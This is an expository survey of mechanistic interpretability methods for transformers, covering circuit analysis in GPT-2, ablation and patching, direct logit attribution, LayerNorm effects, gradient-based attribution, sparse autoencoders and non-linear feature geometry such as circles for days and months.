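# Simplifying assumptions in mechanistic interpretability and the cross-layer computations they miss

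## How a transformer is taken apart, and what is assumed in doing so

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out what each part contributes. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Because no programmer writes out the steps the model uses to answer, researchers have to recover them from the weights. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this work as a cycle in which researchers split the network into pieces, propose a function for each piece, test the proposal against the model's behaviour, and revise it if it fails.

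Even a small model has too many combinations of parts to test them all, so researchers make simplifying assumptions. For example, they assume that they can study one layer alone, or that the contributions of separate parts add together. These assumptions are most likely to mislead when several layers carry out a computation together, because no single part does anything resembling the whole computation.

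*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported a similar move at Anthropic, from seeking complete accounts of a model's mechanisms, which have proved difficult, to safety work expected to be useful within 18 months. Anyone who relies on a partial account needs to know what kind of computation it leaves out.

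### From tokens to logits

Researchers have studied GPT-2 small closely because it is tiny by current standards. OpenAI released the 12-layer language model in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how it completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to output the name that appears only once.

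Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. Each layer contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron). If x₀ is the embedding, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in layer k, then the stream after three layers is

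x₃ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

and after all twelve it is the embedding plus 24 such terms. No part overwrites the stream. A part can delete earlier information only by adding its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself and through which any layer can pass information to any later one. The sum is what makes it possible to take a transformer apart at all. Its terms are not independent, however. The attention layer in layer 3 computes a₃ from the stream as it stands after layer 2, so a change to a₁ will usually change a₃ as well.

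An attention layer is itself a sum. In GPT-2 small it consists of 12 attention heads that run side by side, and each head moves information from some token positions to others. A head does two separable jobs. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") settles which positions the head reads from. It compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at the current position and each earlier one, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern. The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") settles what the head copies from the positions it reads. It multiplies the stream at each of those positions by one fixed matrix. The head's output at position i is

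Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, W_OV is the fixed matrix and xⱼ is the stream at position j. All the nonlinearity is in A. Elhage and colleagues exploit this with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice, once to record every attention pattern and once with the recorded patterns held in place. In a transformer made only of attention layers, and with normalisation ignored, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

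The MLP processes each position separately through a set of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this description as the starting point for interpreting neurons directly. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their small models because they had been much less successful at understanding them.

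After the last layer, layer normalisation rescales the stream, and a final matrix converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because the final matrix acts on a sum, researchers can also calculate a single head's direct effect, which is its contribution to the logits that doesn't pass through any later component.

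### The circuit for indirect object identification

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that researchers think produce one behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps of the computation.

Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They read from the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) act at the last word of the prompt, "to". They read the signal from the second "John" and copy it to "to", where it alters the queries of the name-mover heads. Name-mover heads also act at "to" and copy whichever name they read from to the output. The signal lowers their attention to "John", so they read mostly from "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59, and raise its logit.

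Among the remaining classes, induction heads deliver the same signal as the duplicate-token heads by another route, using previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it. Negative name-mover heads lower the logit of the correct name. Backup name-mover heads mostly take over the copying only when an experimenter has disabled the regular name movers. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs or layer normalisation, so the circuit describes only the attention heads.

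Many of the heads in this circuit use what earlier heads wrote, which researchers call composition. The earlier output can enter the later head's queries, as the S-inhibition signal does in the name movers, or its keys, as the previous-token heads' output does in the induction heads. It can also enter the values, the material the head copies, as the duplicate-token heads' output does in the S-inhibition heads.

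When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They call this measure faithfulness. In a stronger sense, faithfulness means that an explanation matches the steps the model takes, which comparing outputs alone cannot establish.

### Removing and replacing components

The evidence for a circuit comes mostly from ablation, in which an experimenter replaces a component's output and records how the model's answer changes. The simplest replacement is zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026) still uses it for its main experiments, though it warns that zero is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, and zero ablation removes that average along with the rest of the output. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice.

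Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other input. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, point out that neither deletes all the information in a component. Both remove what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant, so the choice of reference set determines which information the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. The averages preserved the grammar, including where names belong, but lost the repetition on which the task depends. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, in which one name always repeats, the ablated heads' outputs would still have indicated that a name was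 repeated. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer shifts. For the example sentence, the second prompt could end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. If the S-inhibition heads carry information about which name repeats, copying their outputs from the second run into the original should shift the answer from "Mary" towards "John".

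Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what a patch tests. Copying an activation from the normal run into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and a component can pass one test and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise measuring the result in logits, because most patching effects add up roughly linearly there, whereas probabilities exaggerate small changes near a threshold and flatten changes elsewhere.

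Wang and colleagues found their circuit with a variant called path patching, which replaces a head's output only as it reaches one chosen target. They first targeted the logits and tested each head in turn. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, caused a large drop in the logit difference, and these were the name movers. They next targeted the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. Targeting the values of those four heads then led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Each round tested at most 144 heads.

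### Features and sparse dictionaries

Engineers built heads and neurons into the architecture, and these divisions may not match the concepts in the text. In one image model, a single neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron polysemantic when it responds strongly to distinct concepts and influences the model's behaviour on each of them. Many researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Researchers assume that the model usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Under that assumption, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions, and projecting the vector onto one direction measures how strongly that feature is present.

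The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model could represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. It is not settled whether language models do this. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model on which much of the early work relied. Cammarata instead blames faults in the model's architecture, along with weak tools.

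The usual instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where each d is a dictionary direction and each z is the strength of one feature on this input. The dictionary has several times more entries than x has dimensions. With a factor of eight, one for GPT-2 small's residual stream would hold 6,144 features. Only a few should be active at once, and training enforces this by minimising the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|). The number that researchers actually care about is the count of active features, whose average is known as L0. But a count changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, which is why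 the standard version penalises the sizes of the z's instead. Other versions simply keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation. It uses a similar set of sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and trace which input features led to which output. Cross-layer transcoders extend the design by letting a feature write to later layers as well. All three are approximations, and each leaves an error that its features do not account for.

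### Why researchers need shortcuts

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ablating each head alone is easy, since it takes 144 experiments, each averaged over many prompts. Ablating every pair takes 10,296 experiments, which is still manageable, and ablating every group of three takes 487,344. There are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, possible sets of heads to ablate, and testing them all at a billion experiments a second would take about 7 × 10^26 years.

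That count leaves out the MLPs, whose 36,864 neurons form about 679 million pairs. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers of 96 heads each, which gives more than 42 million pairs of heads. Exhaustive testing can be impractical even after a circuit has been found. Wang and colleagues wanted to check that their circuit and the full model would respond alike to the removal of any subset of the circuit, but its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They judged the full search intractable and tested samples.

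Seven assumptions of different kinds make the work feasible. One is a fact about the architecture, which adds up components' outputs in the residual stream, though their effects on behaviour may not add up. Another is a guess that training produces models that represent concepts as directions, which could be right for one concept and wrong for another. Testing components one at a time is a choice about which experiments to run.

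| Assumption | What it saves | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add | Researchers can give each component one number and sum the numbers | Components that matter only in combination; later outputs that change when an earlier one does |
| Concepts are directions | One projection measures a concept, and adding one vector changes it | Concepts that need several dimensions or lie along a curve |
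| A head is a unit | GPT-2 small has only 144 heads to label | A head with several jobs; a job that several heads share |
| A behaviour sits in a layer | The search, or an attempt to edit the model, narrows to one place | A process that runs through many layers; a second copy elsewhere |
| A feature belongs to one layer | Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each layer | A feature that several layers build up together |
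| Attention patterns can stay fixed | What a head copies becomes a linear function of its input | The reasons why a head reads from one position and not another |
| Testing one component at a time is enough | 144 ablations replace 2^144 | Components that duplicate one another or take over after a removal |

A single analysis often relies on several of these assumptions at once. Suppose a researcher ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by their direct effect on the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits. The ranking treats heads as units, adds up their contributions and treats the attention patterns as fixed. It would place the name mover heads near the top but not the S-inhibition heads, because they influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend.

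## Adding up contributions: what is exact in the residual stream and what is held fixed

Ranking heads by direct effect assumes that their effects on the answer add up. Components' outputs add exactly in the residual stream, but their effects add only approximately, because nonlinear operations lie between the stream and the logits: the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, the neurons' activation functions, and layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a measure of its size before each layer takes it as input.

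Even one neuron can stop effects from adding up. Suppose a neuron outputs zero until its input exceeds 1.5, and two heads each raise that input by 1. Removing either head reduces the neuron's output to zero, so each head appears responsible for the whole output, and the two effects sum to twice what the neuron produces.

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations because it can merge into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". That scaling makes direct logit attribution, the most common additive measurement, an approximation.

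### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) is the usual estimate of a component's direct effect. Let r be the residual stream at the last position after the last layer, and let c₁, …, cₙ be the vectors that add up to it, namely the embedding and the output of every head and MLP. Before the final matrix converts r into logits, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) computes

LN(r) = γ ⊙ (r − μ)/σ + β

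where μ is the mean of the numbers in r, σ is their standard deviation, γ and β are vectors that training has fixed, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, so they can act on each cₖ separately. If uₜ is the vector for token t in the final matrix, then

logitₜ = Σₖ DLA(cₖ) + β · uₜ

DLA(cₖ) = [γ ⊙ (cₖ − μₖ)/σ] · uₜ

where μₖ is the mean of the numbers in cₖ. To study "Mary" against "John", researchers replace uₜ with the difference between the two names' vectors.

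As bookkeeping this is exact, since the terms sum to the logit apart from a constant. The trouble starts when a researcher reads one term as the difference that the component makes. The direct effect of a component is the change in the logit when an experimenter subtracts its output from the final stream:

DE(cₖ) = LN(r) · uₜ − LN(r − cₖ) · uₜ

Here the second LN computes its own σ from the smaller stream. DLA instead reuses the σ from the original run, as if no component influenced it. Researchers call this freezing LayerNorm.

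A stream of two numbers shows the difference. Suppose one component writes (3, 0), a second writes (0, 4), normalisation scales the stream to length one, and the first number of the result is the logit. The stream is (3, 4), which has length 5 and scales to (0.6, 0.8). With the scale frozen at 5, DLA assigns 0.6 to the first component and zero to the second. Deleting the second component's write leaves (3, 0), which scales to (1, 0). The logit rises from 0.6 to 1 although the first component's write is unchanged, so the second component had a direct effect of −0.4. Deleting only the first component's write lowers the logit from 0.6 to 0, a direct effect of 0.6. The two direct effects sum to 0.2, but the logit was 0.6.

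Removing a write can thus magnify everything left in the stream, which is also one source of self-repair.

### How much the frozen scale costs

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 small by calculating both DLA and the direct effect for every attention head on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%).

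That figure may overstate the problem for comparisons between two logits, such as those for "Mary" and "John", because Baroni and colleagues measured only the correct token's logit. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, point out that such logits in GPT-2 are around −100, and that adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves the prediction unchanged. A small change of scale could shift a logit of −100 considerably, but much of that shift would cancel when one logit is subtracted from another.

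Baroni and colleagues then removed the source of the error by replacing σ in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text, and training the model a little longer so it could adapt. Converting every LayerNorm at once damaged the model irreparably, so they converted them in sequence, over 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With σ constant, DLA equals the direct effect, and the measured error in GPT-2 small fell from 49% to zero.

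On text without tokens that were missing from the retraining data, the converted models predict almost as well as the originals. Their average loss (prediction error) rose by 0.09 from 2.79 for GPT-2 small and by 0.03 from 2.37 for GPT-2 XL. On unfiltered text, the converted GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original. Its median loss was nearly unchanged, so the high average comes from a few sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

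All the converted models were overconfident, partly because conversion disables a computation that works through the LayerNorm scale. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which write large vectors that affect all the logits about equally. Like the (0, 4) write in the example, they matter mainly because they enlarge the stream, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the original model's loss changed noticeably, but the converted model's did not. Extra training without conversion also weakened the neurons but did not disable them. A researcher who freezes LayerNorm while studying the original GPT-2 Medium would miss most of what these neurons do.

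The zero error applies only to the converted models. Baroni and colleagues suggest that researchers can use these models as stand-ins for the originals, with caution, because the internals are similar but not identical. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a 2026 conference version by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, added "small" to the title and left open whether removing LayerNorm scales beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, a family of openly released language models.

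### Writes that later heads erase

DLA can mislead even when the scale causes no error. It multiplies a component's output, as first written to the residual stream, by the final matrix, skipping every layer in between. If a later component adds the negative of that output, the two cancel before reaching the logits, but DLA still gives the first component a score.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of each component's output b remained in the stream a at later points, using the projection ratio

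PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when nothing is left along its direction. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 90% of the earlier head's output.

The six heads were responding to the earlier head, not opposing it by coincidence. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted the earlier head's output from the values the six heads read, the ratio after layer 2 attention stayed at 0.91. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of such "memory management" in 2021. They suggested that the residual stream might need clearing to make room for new information, because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

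To test how erasure affects DLA, Janiak and colleagues wrote four prompts whose most likely next token matched the direction of the early head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to DLA, the early head raised "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its score barely changed. If the head had been using the cupboard sentence to choose "bottom", it should have lost its score, as four other high-scoring heads did in the same test.

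The sum was still exact, with a positive term for the early head and negative terms for the heads that erased its output. Across 30 samples of training text, the early head's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.70. Ranking the terms separately hides this cancellation. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and caution that erasure may not be common elsewhere. They recommend checking DLA on prompts with different correct answers and combining it with activation patching, which also captures effects that pass through later components.

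### Estimating effects from gradients

Activation patching measures those effects properly but needs one run of the model for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculated. Researchers therefore often estimate the result with attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced. If M is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, and a patch would change an activation from a to a′, the estimate is

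ΔM ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a is the rate at which M changes for small changes in the activation. Two ordinary runs give a and a′, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust weights, gives the gradients for every activation in the model. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation roughly 30,000-fold when patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

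The method treats the model as a linear function of each activation, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, though the true effects may not add up this way. The scores of heads in different layers do not add up this way, because the estimate for a head in layer 7 already includes the effect of whatever it changes in layer 8.

In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for individual heads but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. A linear approximation works well only for small changes, and replacing the entire residual stream is a large change.

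A linear approximation can fail when attention saturates. When only one key changes, the attention weight follows an S-shaped curve in the attention score. At a score of 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the score to −6, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.03. It actually falls by 0.995, so the gradient misses nearly all of the head's dependence on that key.

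Cancellation produces a similar mistake. Suppose a component raises the answer's score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the effect through later layers by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues found both errors in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and designed a variant, AtP*, to reduce them. For queries and keys, AtP* recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that a direct and an indirect effect can't cancel in every pass. Kramár and colleagues were most concerned about components that the estimate wrongly ranks low. A researcher who then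 patches the top-ranked components will discover any that don't matter, but will never test the ones the estimate missed.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed flat gradients by sampling several points on the curve. Its method, EAP-IG, scores the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections. The method moves from one prompt's embeddings to the other's in five steps and averages the gradients across them. If an activation matters anywhere between the prompts, at least one of the steps may reveal it.

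They compared EAP-IG with the single-gradient version, EAP, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's top 100 or 200 connections did not form a connected path from input to output, and its circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 connections. EAP-IG did not have this problem. On the IOI task, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits based on real patching soon exceeded 80%.

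Baroni and colleagues found attribution patching no more accurate in their converted GPT-2 small than in the ordinary model, although LayerNorm had been an obvious possible cause of the remaining error. They tested the method on the residual stream, where it is known to perform badly, and concluded that other nonlinear operations were probably responsible.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, reached a compatible conclusion by expanding the true effect one term further. With δ = a′ − a,

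ΔM = (∂M/∂a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. They found that H depends mostly on how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature at the patched neuron itself was almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), and correcting for that local curvature made the estimates worse.

The same expansion contains an explicit term for why contributions don't simply add. If a researcher patches components i and j together, the change in M includes the cross term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, which cannot be attributed to either component alone. Zhang and Wang did not measure these cross terms because their number grows with the square of the number of components.

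They did measure the error for single components, and reduced it by calculating the H term in five short steps along the path from a to a′. The figures below are average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The greater-than task asks for a plausible end year in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17".

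| Model and task | Attribution patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 56.9% |

On IOI, the errors are about the same in the 8-billion-parameter Llama as in GPT-2 small, and the extra term removes most of them. The term barely helps for factual recall, so knowing how the gradient changes along the path isn't enough to predict a patch's effect. Even when the average error is 18%, the estimate for a single head can be far off. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of head 11 in layer 4, which belongs to the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 27th by attribution patching and 7th by real patching.

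### Holding every selection fixed

The best results for the additive view come from UNPACK, the method Chen and colleagues proposed in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. It describes both heads and MLPs as calculating scores from the stream, converting them into weights with a nonlinear function, and using the weights to combine a set of vectors. The weights are the attention pattern in a head and the neurons' activations in an MLP. UNPACK fixes these weights and the LayerNorm scales at their values from one run. The model then becomes a network of linear connections, so a researcher can trace credit for a logit back to the input tokens without gradients or interventions.

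Chen and colleagues first tested the strengths of individual connections. The interaction score between an earlier component and a later MLP is the length of the vector that the component adds to the inputs of the MLP's neurons. For a later head, the score is how unevenly the component's contribution to the attention scores is spread across positions, since raising every attention score equally would not change the softmax's output. The researchers added up each component's interaction scores over all later heads or all later MLPs, then subtracted the component's output from what those heads or MLPs read and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

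Ranking components by interaction score gave a similar order to ranking them by damage. Chen and colleagues compared the two rankings within each layer of five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. The average correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention and from 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs. They did not decline with model size, and the largest model averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs.

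These correlations concern the order of the effects, not their size. Chen and colleagues also chose five components per layer to cover the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than components with similar scores. More importantly, an interaction score only covers the computation up to the input to the softmax or the activation function. Up to that point contributions add, apart from the LayerNorm scale and, for attention, the other half of the query-key product. The test therefore supports adding up contributions to a component's input, but it gives little evidence about whether frozen weights remain a good approximation over a path through many layers.

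Chen and colleagues tested longer paths separately, on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They traced credit backwards from heads in the circuit and looked for three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. All three appeared near the top of the rankings. For example, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the name movers' queries.

Those rankings left out layer 0, whose heads otherwise took many of the top places. To find out why, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on matched prompts with three different names, which leave no IOI task to solve. Credit fell sharply for the later-layer heads that path patching had identified. One S-inhibition head's share of the credit flowing into the name movers dropped from 1.5% to 0.6%. But head 8 in layer 0 received nearly the same share on both sets, 13.3% on the IOI prompts and 13.6% on the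 controls.

Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias term, adding a constant whatever the prompt. These contributions are real, but they don't explain how the model picks the right name. The evidence, as with the early head in GELU-4L, was a score that stayed the same when the relevant part of the input changed. Finding it required a control prompt. Chen and colleagues had no control prompt for the greater-than task, so they could not separate the components that compare years from those that contribute to every prompt.

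## Treating concepts as straight directions

Tracing credit through a model identifies the vectors that affected an answer, but not what those vectors represent. To interpret them, researchers usually assume that concepts are directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It has a strong form, in which every concept has a direction, and a weak form, in which only some do. The architecture doesn't settle whether either form is true. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, but those outputs could be points on a curve as easily as multiples of fixed directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

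### What directions make easy

Suppose truthfulness has a direction φ of length one, so that its dot product with an activation h, φ · h, measures how strongly the model represents a statement as true. Adding a positive multiple of φ to h, called steering, should make the model treat the statement as more true. Subtracting (φ · h)φ from h removes the concept. The same φ should work on any input.

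However, a model may need different vectors to write a concept and to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product can recover each weight. If a model writes (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", a dot product with (1, 0) responds to both concepts, so reading "cat" alone requires a different vector, such as (1, −1).

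Early evidence for the hypothesis came from word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, which produced directions that matched semantic concepts. Researchers later found directions in language models for the truth of a statement and for the latitude and longitude of a place. Barez and colleagues credit the hypothesis to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, and count successful probing and steering as support for the weak form. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender and refusal among the properties that researchers have both predicted from a single vector and changed by intervening along it. These examples don't show that every concept has a direction, and the paper calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

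### Days and months on a circle

Days of the week are an obvious candidate for an exception because they repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the days arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. Months also formed circles in both models, as did the years of the 20th century in GPT-2.

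Two unrelated features can look like one two-dimensional feature when plotted together. Engels and colleagues therefore called a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle passes this test because its coordinates constrain each other. Real activations meet the definition only to a degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on how closely they met it. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

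To test whether models use the circles, the researchers wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, they trained a linear probe that mapped an activation to the point

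(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

where d is the number of the day. To turn "Monday" into "Thursday", they moved those two coordinates to Thursday's point and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the results suggested that the angle encodes the day.

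Analyzing one direction at a time would misdescribe this circle of days. With Monday at angle zero, projecting the circle onto Monday's direction gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62. "One day later" also has no single direction. The step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way to the step from Thursday to Friday, with a cosine of −0.90. A sparse autoencoder would probably divide the circle into many entries, and a list of those entries would not show the order of the days.

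Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in a looser sense, since each lies in a flat plane that a linear probe can find. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defends the hypothesis more strongly, finding that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that are each one-dimensional. A circle alone therefore doesn't prove that the model calculates with it.

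### A circle the model does not rotate

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August halfway round the month circle, which would also give the answer.

Feucht and colleagues located the addition in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. For each task, they searched for a subspace of a few dimensions that carried the answer, then copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a month question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, if one also counts outputs that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Month questions with sums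 of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. At the last token, they could not reliably find a month circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition had happened.

Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the others in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86%. The neurons write the sum onto several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For instance, 14 and 24 share a position on the circle with period 10 but have different positions on the circle with period 20.

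This result limits what the earlier interventions can establish. Engels and colleagues showed that changing a day's position on the circle changes the answer, but that is also compatible with a model that reads the day from the circle and then adds ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B and did not work out how its later layers convert the sum back into a month. But the curved representation of the sum is part of the calculation, so explaining the answer by addition instead of rotation does not restore the assumption of one direction per concept.

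### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a larger and more natural example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. It receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and tested the model on it.

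When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Yet a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. A probe this accurate therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. On the spiral (cos t, sin t, t), for example, the third coordinate predicts t perfectly, but the points don't lie on a line.

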